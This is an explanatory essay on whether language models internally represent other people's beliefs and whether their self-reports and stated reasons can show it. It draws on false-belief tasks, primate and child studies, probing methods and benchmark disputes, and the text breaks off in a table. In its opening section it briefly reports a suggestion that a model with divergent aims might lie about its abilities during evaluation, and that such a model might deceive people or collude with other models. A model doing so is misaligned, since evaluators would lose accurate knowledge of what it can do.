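# Can a language model's self-reports show what it represents about other minds?

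## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People often ask chatbots about other people, such as what a colleague meant by an email or whether a customer knows that the price has changed. To answer, the model has to ascribe knowledge, belief, desire or intention to somebody. Psychologists call this *mental-state attribution* or *theory of mind*, and language models do it fluently. They also give reasons for their attributions and, if asked, describe how they arrived at them. It is much less clear whether any of this shows that the model internally represents what the other person knows or believes.

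The question matters in practice. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) argues that a model with an advanced theory of mind could infer people's beliefs and preferences from an innocuous conversation, deceive them in more targeted ways, or collude with other models. Asking the model would be the easiest way to check for these abilities. But Nguyen also suggests that a model whose aims differ from its developers' might lie about its abilities during an evaluation, and even a model without such aims could be wrong about what it can do.

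### What a model can say about Anna

Anna watches Ben paint a cup blue. She leaves the room, and while she is out Ben repaints the cup red. Somebody gives this story to a language model and asks what colour Anna thinks the cup is. The reply may contain any of the following:

- "Anna thinks it is blue." This is an *attribution answer*, the model's answer to a question about what another agent knows or believes.
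- "She did not see the repainting." This is a *stated reason*, the text a model gives, before or after its answer, as the grounds for it.
- "I kept track of what Anna saw." This is an *introspective report*, a model's statement about its own internal state or process.

The three support different conclusions, but they often appear in one paragraph and in the same confident tone, so readers can easily believe or disbelieve them together.

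The attribution answer is about Anna. If it is correct, the model got this story right, but we can't tell how from the answer alone.

In the sentence "Anna thinks it is blue because she did not see the repainting", the stated reason is an event in the story, and it is a good explanation of Anna's mistaken belief. A reader can easily infer that her absence also led the model to write "blue", but that is a separate claim about *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated reason names what actually determined the answer. A reason that the model writes after its answer cannot have produced the answer, although it may still correctly describe what did.

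Only the introspective report is about the model. Suppose a model answers such questions by a crude rule: give the first colour the story mentions. It will correctly answer that Anna thinks the cup is blue. It may correctly add that she did not see the repainting, since the story makes that plain. If it then claims that it kept track of what Anna saw, the claim is false, but a reader could not tell this from the rest of the reply. A rule like this, which uses surface features of the text to get the right answer without tracking anyone's belief, is a *shortcut*.

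### Where the false-belief task comes from

The cup story is a *false-belief task*, a story in which a character's belief has become untrue, followed by a question that a reader should be able to answer correctly only by tracking that belief. The task's history starts with a chimpanzee study by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who introduced the phrase "theory of mind" for attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do.

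Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with years of laboratory training. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that, for instance, hung too high or lay outside the bars with a box in the way. They froze the last five seconds of each tape and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that she thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them.

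Premack and Woodruff conceded that the experiment could not settle this. Sarah might have been completing a sequence of events familiar from her own life, or choosing what she would have done in the man's place. Later tests gave evidence against the second possibility, since her choices changed with the actor. She tended to pick good outcomes for her favourite trainer and mishaps for a man she showed no affection for. Premack and Woodruff also said that a better test would have to separate what Sarah knows about the world from what she knows about somebody else's knowledge of it.

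Several commentators saw that a false belief can distinguish tracking what someone believes from tracking the state of the world. According to *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out that one individual can often predict what another will do just by looking at the actual state of things. If there is chocolate in the basket and a hungry person is searching for food, the basket is a fair guess, and making it requires no thought about what the person believes. In the cup example, if Ben had left the cup blue, "Anna thinks it is blue" would be correct, but a system that ignored Anna and reported the cup's colour would give the same answer. Once Ben has repainted it, that system answers "red" and a system that tracks Anna's belief answers "blue".

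Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, proposed a similar design in which a chimpanzee sees a key turned, or a box secretly removed, while the other party is not looking, and researchers test whether her predictions follow what that party saw. Bennett cautioned that a sufficiently elaborate set of rules about behaviour could always produce the same predictions without any mention of beliefs. The case for crediting the animal with beliefs about beliefs therefore depends on its being much simpler to reach the prediction by way of what the other party thinks. That argument is reasonable for a creature whose intermediate steps nobody can inspect. It is weaker for a language model, which is large enough to hold a great many special-purpose rules, but researchers can inspect the model's intermediate steps.

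According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists at first answered Premack and Woodruff's question with "no" and set it aside, while researchers on child development took it up. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first version for children in 1983. In their stories, the best known of which is about a boy called Maxi and his chocolate, a character puts an object in one place and somebody moves it while he is away. The child then has to indicate where the character will look when he comes back. None of the three-to-four-year-olds got both stories right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Forgetting was not the main problem, since the four-to-six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of cases.

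Wimmer and Perner then extended the stories. The character now wants either to mislead a rival about where the object is or to inform a friend truthfully. Because he is mistaken about its location, his lie will send the rival to the place where the object really is, and his honest advice will send the friend to the wrong one. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also correctly predicted where he would send the other person 85% of the time. So the belief they ascribed to him also constrained what they inferred about his other actions. This is more convincing evidence than a single correct response, and we would want something like it from a language model too.

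The task has well-known limits. Bloom and German stress that the child must also follow two characters, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where the character *will* look, not where he *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a version that involves an outdated photograph instead of a belief, so their failure may be poor evidence about their grasp of minds in particular. Bloom and German did regard success as informative in a child or an animal. It is weaker evidence in a language model, because the model's training text may contain the test stories and their answers, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

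Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, describe growing evidence that infants are sensitive to other people's false beliefs well before the age of about four, when children pass the standard test. Infants show this sensitivity in how they engage with events as they unfold, without making any judgement about what will happen. Perner and Roessler interpret it as implicit knowledge of regularities rather than explicit consideration of another person's perspective, though others in the field disagree. Whoever is right, what a person can state about another's belief can differ from what guides that person's expectations, and there is no obvious reason to assume that the two always match in a machine.

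### What happens inside a language model

A language model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the list at every position and can use the lists at earlier positions to do so. This is how the numbers at the word "Anna" in the question come to depend on the earlier sentence in which she left the room. The numbers computed at each layer and position are the model's *activations*, and they change with every text. The *weights* are the numbers that training has fixed, and they determine how the activations in one layer produce those in the next.

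The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "Anna thinks the cup is" it might give "blue" a high probability, "red" a lower one and "Tuesday" almost none. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The network may develop a separate record of what Anna believes if that helps with prediction, but the procedure doesn't require one.

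A *reasoning model* works in the same way, except that it first writes intermediate text, which it can reread before answering. For the cup, it might write that Anna left before the repainting and so still thinks the cup is blue. The final answer may then depend heavily on that written line, and much less on anything the network computed while reading the story. Some philosophers hold that a notebook a person reliably consults is part of that person's thinking, and Van Duijn and colleagues apply this idea to programs that give a model external storage. By the same logic, one could say that the model and its written notes together keep track of Anna. The word "internal" is better kept for the activations, since otherwise a model would count as representing Anna's belief internally whenever it wrote the belief down.

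### What counts as an internal representation

Researchers have two main tools for finding out what activations contain and what they do.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To probe for beliefs, they run many stories through the model, record the activations, and test whether the classifier can predict from the activations alone what the character in a new story believes.

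A *causal intervention* changes chosen activations while the model runs, to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If a pattern represents Anna's belief that the cup is blue, replacing it with the pattern for green should make the model answer that Anna thinks the cup is green, and still answer that the cup is actually red.

These tools let us define an *internal representation* fairly strictly, as a pattern in the model's activations that carries information about something and that the model uses to produce its output. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar distinction when they sort evidence into behavioural (the model's answers), representational (what its activations encode) and mechanistic (whether the model causally uses what they encode) levels. They regard mechanistic evidence as the strongest. Their representational level is looser than the definition above because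 it requires only that the information be present.

Both conditions are needed. The activations hold a great deal of information about the text, much of which may play no part in a given answer, so a probe can succeed by finding information the model doesn't use for that answer. A powerful enough classifier may also learn to solve the task itself from other information in the activations, in which case the belief it outputs is partly the result of its own computation. With an intervention, if researchers disturb some activations and the answer changes, those activations mattered, but they might have carried the order of events or the grammar of the question and nothing about Anna.

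The clearest example of a pattern that meets both conditions comes from a board game. In a 2023 experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, Li and colleagues trained a small network only to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes nonetheless recovered the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and not on the real one. A follow-up by Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler, linear probe could also read the board if it labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A model could easily represent beliefs, too, in terms that a researcher doesn't expect. It might have no pattern for "Anna believes the cup is blue" but have one for something like "Anna was absent for the last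 change", and work out the belief from that when a question requires it. A researcher who probes only for the belief could miss the pattern the model uses.

The pattern also has to represent Anna's belief rather than something that happens to match it. In the original story, the colour Anna believes the cup to be and the first colour mentioned are both blue. If Anna instead stays in the room and watches Ben repaint the cup, her belief changes to red, but the first colour mentioned is still blue. A pattern that represents her belief has to change when her belief does.

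This makes it clear what would make an introspective report true. "I kept track of what Anna saw", read as a claim about the activations, is correct if some pattern in them carried information about what Anna saw and the answer depended on that pattern. In principle, probes and interventions can test both conditions. In practice, they require access to the weights, so most of this research is limited to small models and narrow tasks, except where the developers of the largest models do it themselves. In their survey, van Duijn and colleagues call the behavioural evidence on theory of mind in language models extensive and the evidence from inside the models sparse.

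## Why a correct answer or a good reason does not settle what is represented

Because there is so little evidence from inside the models, it matters a lot how much we can infer about the process behind an answer from the answer itself or the reason given for it. Psychologists and philosophers had argued over this question in chimpanzees and people for decades before language models existed.

### A rule about behaviour can give the same answers

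A model that always names the first colour in the story gives the wrong answer if Anna stays in the room and watches the repainting. A better rule is that a character will say an object has whatever colour it had when she was last in the room. This rule gives "blue" if Anna leaves before the repainting and "red" if she stays. It uses only what an onlooker could observe, such as who was present and what people go on to say, and includes nothing about what Anna believes.

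Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, raised this difficulty for research on apes. They accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what will happen next. But they doubt that chimpanzees also think of the behaviour as coming from a mental state.

Povinelli and Vonk's main example is a set of experiments in which Hare, Call and Tomasello made a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food. An experimenter hid the food in one of two cups between them and let the subordinate in first. The subordinate often went for the food if only it had watched the hiding, but was less likely to if the dominant had watched too. Povinelli and Vonk argue that the subordinate didn't need to understand what the dominant knew to behave this way. It only needed a rule such as "leave the food alone if that dominant was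 facing it when it was put there". Bringing in a different dominant, who had not watched, doesn't rule out this kind of explanation, because the subordinate could still reason that the dominant who was there will go for the food and the one who wasn't probably won't.

Bennett replied that an explanation in terms of beliefs might be much simpler than one in terms of such rules. Povinelli and Vonk think the rules are simpler. An ape that concludes "he knows where the food is" has to infer this from something, such as the direction he was facing. So it needs both the behavioural category and the mental one, while an ape that only follows a rule about behaviour needs just the behavioural category.

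That is convincing for a single experiment, but less so when many kinds of evidence bear on many kinds of behaviour. Suppose Anna could learn the cup's colour in four ways: by seeing it, from a photograph, from Ben, or from the paint on his brush. Suppose five things depend on what she has learned, such as what she says, which cup she fetches and whether she is surprised when she returns. Linking each source to each result separately would take 4 × 5 = 20 rules. A system that first forms a single record of what colour Anna thinks the cup is needs only 4 + 5 = 9 links, and a new source adds only one more. Such a record would change when Anna's belief changed and would guide every answer that depends on that belief, so it would be reasonable to call it a representation of her belief.

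Povinelli and Vonk accept that mental states could be the simpler explanation for an imaginary set of data, but they deny that this is true of the actual data on chimpanzees. Call and Tomasello, among others, disagree. They think the successful experiments are so varied that a separate rule for each one looks contrived.

To get past the impasse, Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test that relies on the animal's own experience. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket that leaves her in darkness when it is over her head, and a blue one that she can see through. Then, for the first time, she sees people wearing the buckets and can beg from one of them. If she picks the person in the blue bucket, she is probably thinking of that person as able to see her. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that the test is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own objection. The objection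 might apply because a chimpanzee who could not get at anything with the red bucket on could expect the same of anyone wearing it, without thinking about seeing. Andrews would rather abandon tests of prediction and study whether animals look for an explanation when somebody behaves oddly.

Kano and colleagues ran a related experiment with great apes in 2019, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance but that some of the apes had learned they could see through. Those apes' eye movements suggested that they used this experience to anticipate where a person behind the barrier would search. Researchers still disagree. Vonk (2020) describes a growing willingness to credit several species with such abilities, alongside continuing scepticism. Povinelli, looking back after twenty years, is less hopeful than he was that experiments can settle the question.

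The bucket test has no obvious counterpart for a model that only processes text. The behaviour-rule problem may be worse there, because the training text is full of words like "thinks" and "knows". The model can observe these words much as a chimpanzee can observe a turned head, and it could learn a rule for when to produce them. But experimenters can write as many stories as they like, and they need to exclude only the plausible rules. For example, if Anna leaves the room but watches the repainting through a window, the last-in-the-room rule gives "blue", but she believes the colour is red. Researchers can also search the model's activations for the shared record, which nobody could do with Hare's chimpanzees.

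### The same answer from a different computation

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the disagreement about these models to an ambiguity in what it means to "have" a theory of mind. Suppose a person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by a process *f*, while a model receives a description of the same action and arrives at *M′* by a process *f′*. A researcher can ask whether the model matches human behaviour (*M′* = *M*) or whether it also matches the human computation (*f′* = *f*). The same process would produce the same answers, but a different process could produce them too.

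They compare this with multiplication. A program could look up products in a table, and its programmer could add the missing entry whenever it failed on a problem. Its score would keep rising, but it would still only be looking up answers. Something similar can happen when a company retrains a chatbot on the test questions it got wrong.

A model might also answer a false-belief question correctly by relying on general knowledge. In another of their examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

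According to Hu and colleagues, most studies that credit language models with a theory of mind show that their answers match people's. Most studies that deny it alter the stories to reveal differences in how models and people reach their answers. Both groups can therefore be right. But wrong answers need to be interpreted as carefully as right ones, because an altered story may also require a better memory or more knowledge of how objects behave. If Anna watches through frosted glass, a model could answer wrongly because it misunderstands the glass.

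Hu and colleagues argue that evaluation should focus on the computation, but psychologists don't agree on what computation people use. People may have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions and use it to reason backward from actions, or they may simulate the other person's decision in their own minds. They may also map visible features fairly directly onto mental states, in which case some of what looks like a shortcut in a model would resemble what people do.

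More exact hypotheses would help. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a theory of mind as a small programming language with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Someone reasoning about a particular situation would in effect write a program in that language. Changing the language's rules gives a different theory of mind, such as that of a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. With such a formal description, researchers can ask which theory, if any, a neural network implements.

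A model could represent Anna's belief in a way that no human does. Showing that it represents her belief therefore doesn't require showing that it computes as people do, but it does require more than comparing answers. Looking at the model's activations doesn't remove the need for a definition, because researchers still have to decide which patterns would count as theory of mind, as Hu and colleagues point out.

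### Good reasons that did not cause the choice

Stated reasons may be inaccurate, even though they seem to offer more than answers because they are about how the answers came to be. The best-known evidence against taking them at face value comes from people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and virtually everybody denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked directly.

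The researchers made this finding by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of garments. A planned experiment gave a similar result. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs, some of which were likely to prompt a particular word later. For instance, learning "ocean-moon" might make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

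Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about such influences judge what would plausibly have caused a response like theirs, rather than remembering the process. This also explains why people are sometimes right, since plausible causes are often the real ones.

Nisbett and Bellows tested the idea by giving participants a long file on a woman applying for a counselling job. They varied five details in the file, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then said how each detail had affected their judgments. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

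For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. The participants' reports were much less accurate for the other judgements, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description of the situation. For a language model, this is a test of *privileged access*, the model's ability to report facts about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data could not infer equally well.

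The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The influence they manipulated may not have been the main cause of a choice, so someone who named another cause could have been right. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And reports collected afterwards don't rule out that people could notice such influences at the time, with practice and attention.

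*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objects to treating a match between participants and observers as evidence that participants lack access, because two people can give the same report when one introspects and the other makes a sound guess. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found signs of access. The experiment's correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they compare average reports with average effects for just five facts, and averages don't show what influenced a given participant. These criticisms cast doubt on the strong claim that people have no access to their reasoning, but much less on the weaker claim that people can sincerely offer a good reason that had little to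 do with their choice.

Nearly anybody would give "She did not see the repainting" as the reason for answering "blue". An observer who had read the cup story but knew nothing about the model could have written it, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard it is no evidence of access, even if it is true. The actual cause might be as unexpected as the position of the stockings. For example, the model might have answered "blue" because the story mentioned blue first. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the order of the colours and see whether the answer changes with it, much as researchers have since done with other hidden influences on models' stated reasoning.

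### Does self-knowledge use the same faculty as mindreading?

Whether a system can do better than an observer depends on how it gets information about itself. There is a long-running dispute about how people do this.

In the early 1990s the psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that people understand their own minds with the same everyday theory that they apply to others. Some of the evidence came from showing young children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils. Many three-year-olds then said that another child who had not looked inside would think it held pencils, and that they had thought so themselves before opening it. A single immature theory would explain why the two mistakes occur together. The philosopher Peter Carruthers also holds that people use one faculty to understand both themselves and others. In his view, people have more evidence about themselves, such as inner speech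 and mental images, but the faculty must still interpret this evidence to work out what they have judged or decided.

Alvin Goldman takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks that people detect their own current states by introspection and understand others largely by simulation, which means imagining their situation and attributing the resulting mental state to them. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a separate monitoring mechanism. From the belief *the cup is red*, it can produce the belief *I believe that the cup is red* without interpreting behaviour. They can explain the children's mistakes by noting that the question was about a past belief, whereas the monitor deals with present ones. They also distinguish detecting a mental state from explaining what caused it, and their view is compatible with the stocking results because they think people explain themselves with the same methods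 they use to explain others.

If a language model worked as Gopnik or Carruthers describe, it would produce introspective reports by applying theory of mind to itself. Its report "I kept track of what Anna saw" would be based on what it had learned about careful readers, and perhaps on its own earlier output. The report might well be true, but anyone with the same transcript and a good understanding of such models could make it too. A model that misjudged Anna would also be likely to misjudge itself. Its self-reports would therefore be a poor independent check on the mental states it attributes to others.

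Separate access would make self-reports more useful, but only for a limited range of claims. A monitor of the kind Nichols and Stich propose could turn *Anna thinks the cup is blue* into *I believe that Anna thinks the cup is blue*. That report would be good evidence that the model holds this view of Anna. It would not show whether the model reached the view by following what Anna saw or by applying the last-in-the-room rule, so it would not confirm the claim "I kept track of what Anna saw."

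A language model might also have neither faculty. People have written a great deal about their own thinking, and a model could learn to continue a text with similar remarks. The dispute about humans doesn't settle which possibility is true of a model, so experiments on machine introspection need a known internal state to compare with the report.

### How much a correct answer should change our minds

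Answers and reasons do count for something, and a calculation with invented figures gives a sense of how much. Suppose we begin with even odds that a model tracks Anna's belief or uses a shortcut. A model that tracks beliefs gives the right answer with a good reason 95% of the time. A shortcut model manages it 80% of the time, because the shortcut works on ordinary stories and the reason is easy to supply. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model tracks beliefs, once we have seen a good response, is

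0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The response has moved us from 50% to about 54%. It looks impressive, but a shortcut model would have produced it nearly as often.

In a controlled pair of stories, Anna leaves before the repainting in the first and stays to watch it in the second. The model passes only if it answers "blue" to the first and "red" to the second. Suppose a tracking model passes 90% of the time, and a model that names the first colour passes 10% of the time, by luck. Starting again from even odds, a pass raises the probability that the model is tracking to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90. A sceptic who starts at 10% would end at 50% after the pair, but only at about 12% after the ordinary story.

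Testing more ordinary stories doesn't provide enough evidence. Ten good responses would raise the probability from 50% to about 85% if each were independent evidence, but a shortcut that works on one standard story usually works on the next, so the responses aren't independent.

The result for the controlled pair depends on which shortcuts we considered. Suppose the model is equally likely to track beliefs, name the first colour, or apply the last-in-the-room rule, which also passes the pair 90% of the time. Passing then raises the probability that the model tracks beliefs from 33% to only 47%, since 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.47. This illustrates Povinelli and Vonk's objection, because the pair nearly rules out naming the first colour but leaves the last-in-the-room rule as likely as belief tracking. The next pair has to separate those two, for instance by putting Anna at the window.

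### From a model's own beliefs to beliefs about Anna

Researchers who look inside a model also have to say what counts as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four requirements for an internal pattern to count as belief-like, each of which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true, they argue, may be a good way to predict text. Their requirements are for the model's own beliefs, such as that Paris is in France, and need some changes to fit beliefs that the model ascribes to somebody else.

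| Requirement | For the model's own beliefs | For beliefs it ascribes to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On settled facts that the model should know, what researchers decode is mostly true | What researchers decode matches Anna's belief in the story, including where she is wrong |
| Coherence | The beliefs fit together logically and survive rewording | Anna's beliefs survive rewording and mostly fit together, but may contradict the facts |
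| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects, from cities to numbers | One method works across characters, objects and ways of finding things out |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern as a belief when it produces text | The model relies on the pattern for what Anna will say and do |

Accuracy changes the most. Only cases where Anna's belief is false can show whether a probe detects her belief or the truth, and the same is true of the model's answers.

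Accuracy is also a weak requirement by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes had been right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. Similarly, a probe for Anna's belief could just as easily have detected the colour of the cup when she was last in the room.

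Negation also complicates coherence, because "not" can go in two places in a sentence about somebody's belief. If Anna has never heard of the cup, "Anna does not think that the cup is red" is true, but "Anna thinks that the cup is not red" isn't.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a convenience for researchers, since a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way that would be hard to read. They report some weak evidence against uniformity even in a model's own beliefs, where the pattern for truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity also matters in Anna's case because a model that used one pattern for what characters see, another for what they hear and a third for what they read might have separate rules instead of a shared record.

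An ascribed belief can also be wrong because Anna is mistaken about the cup or because the model is mistaken about what she believes. If a probe gives "red" for Anna in the original story, researchers need to check whether the model also answers that she thinks the cup is red. If it does, the probe may have correctly detected the model's mistake.

To test whether a model uses the pattern, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest altering it and checking whether the model performs worse when its beliefs become less accurate. They warn that the result is hard to interpret for a model's own beliefs, because true beliefs would help an honest model and a deceptive one do different things. The test partly reverses for Anna, because changing her ascribed belief from blue to red makes it true but should make the model's answer about her wrong. The change should also affect other answers that depend on her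 belief, so that the model now answers that she won't be surprised when she comes back.

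## Tests that ask the model what someone else believes

Most research on theory of mind in language models relies on attribution answers. Researchers give a model a story, ask what a character believes, and count the correct replies. How well this count measures theory of mind depends on which shortcuts the stories allow, and researchers have found these shortcuts mostly by criticizing one another's results.

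### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski circulated a paper in which OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a new set of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children solve. Half the stories followed the pattern of Maxi's chocolate, where somebody moves an object while its owner is away. In the other half, a character finds a closed container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the model has to complete a sentence about what the character believes is inside.

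Tomer Ullman replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of his stories, the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. Ullman made four changes to each type of story. For each change, a different rule that gives the right answer on the original story fails on the altered one.

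| Story | Alteration | Rule that now gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading label | The bag is transparent | She believes the label on a closed container |
| Misleading label | She cannot read | She believes any label she looks at |
| Misleading label | A friend she trusts has told her what is inside | The label outweighs what she has heard |
| Misleading label | She filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The label outweighs what she remembers |
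| Moved object | The containers are transparent | She thinks the object is where it was when she was last in the room |
| Moved object | The object lies on top of the containers, not inside them | The same rule, since she can see the object when she returns |
| Moved object | Somebody phones to tell her about the move | Anyone who was away does not know |
| Moved object | The question is about the person who moved it | Name the first place, whoever the question is about |

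Ullman argued that researchers should be sceptical by default and give a striking failure more weight than a high average, because a shortcut can produce a high average. That seems right as long as the failure has only one explanation. Hu and colleagues' caution about altered stories applies here, since a model could fail by misunderstanding transparent plastic rather than belief.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on six tasks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Some of the test stories were standard ones with changes like Ullman's. The models had some success, but success on one version of a task did not reliably carry over to another.

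Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), is much stricter. It has 40 tasks written for the study, each with eight short scenarios. One is a false-belief story, and three are closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because somebody has told her what is in the container. The other four are the same stories with the two possible answers swapped. A model solves the task only if it gets all eight right. GPT-3.5, which had scored 93%, now solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-old children.

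This scoring makes it hard to solve a task with a crude rule. A model that guessed between two answers would get all eight scenarios right once in 256 tries, and one that always ascribed a false belief would solve no tasks. Occasional errors also lower the score sharply. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the scenarios right would solve only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the tasks, and GPT-4, which solved 75% of the tasks, would have got about 96% of the scenarios right. So GPT-4 was clearly doing something better than naming the first place or repeating the label. However, the controls did not include most of Ullman's alterations.

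Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did poorly on faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. When asked whether the speaker knew, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not contain this information. When the researchers instead asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, it nearly always chose correctly, so its earlier wrong answers had concealed an ability. Llama 2 outperformed people on the original question, but apparently because it tended to say that speakers did not know, whatever the story.

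### How much comes from word statistics

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a test story was in GPT-4's training text, and results are hard to repeat because companies withdraw old models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used twelve scenarios, each in sixteen versions. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". Every passage mentions each place twice, and the places mentioned first and last vary between versions.

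The models did not have to write anything. For each passage, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the two places and computed

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge).

Positive log odds favour the garage, where David left the wine. A model is *sensitive* to what David knows if its log odds are higher when he missed the move than when he saw it. This is a weaker requirement than answering correctly. A model with log odds of 3 when he missed the move and 1 when he saw it is sensitive, but it favours the garage both times, so it is right only when he missed the move.

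Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive in this sense. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best models reached 74.5%. People who completed the same passages got 82.7% right. Models with ten times as many weights scored about eight percentage points higher.

Trott and colleagues also used the models to test how much of people's performance could come from language alone. They predicted 613 people's answers from each model's log odds, then added whether the character had seen the move as a second predictor. This improved the predictions for all 41 models, which should not have happened if the patterns the models had learned from text were enough to account for the human answers. Even the best-matching model's log odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another.

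This shows that people's sensitivity to what others know goes beyond what these models have picked up from text, but not how the 14 sensitive models acquired theirs. "Word statistics" in this kind of study means whatever a network has learned from predicting text, which could be a crude association or a record of who believes what. The models were also fairly small, so the eight-point gap between the best of them and people may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

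Human behaviour did fall within the models' range in one respect. People and models both ascribed false beliefs more often when the sentence said that a character "thinks" something than when it described where he went to look. This makes sense, since writers often use "thinks" when the thought is mistaken. But the word also gives a model a cue, unrelated to what David saw, that his belief is false.

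### Tracking David or tracking the wine

The best models in that study were from the OLMo 2 family, whose developers also publish *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at intervals during training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same stories to a series of these checkpoints and to some from an older family, Pythia. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and stayed around chance at every size. The two larger OLMo 2 models were trained on four to five trillion tokens and improved, but only late in training. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not improve, despite training on a similar amount of text, so a model apparently needs to be both large enough and trained on enough text.

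The word "thinks" had a large effect. Averaged over the checkpoints from its initial training, the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights gave the right place this often:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the…" | "David goes to get the wine from the…" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David watched the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

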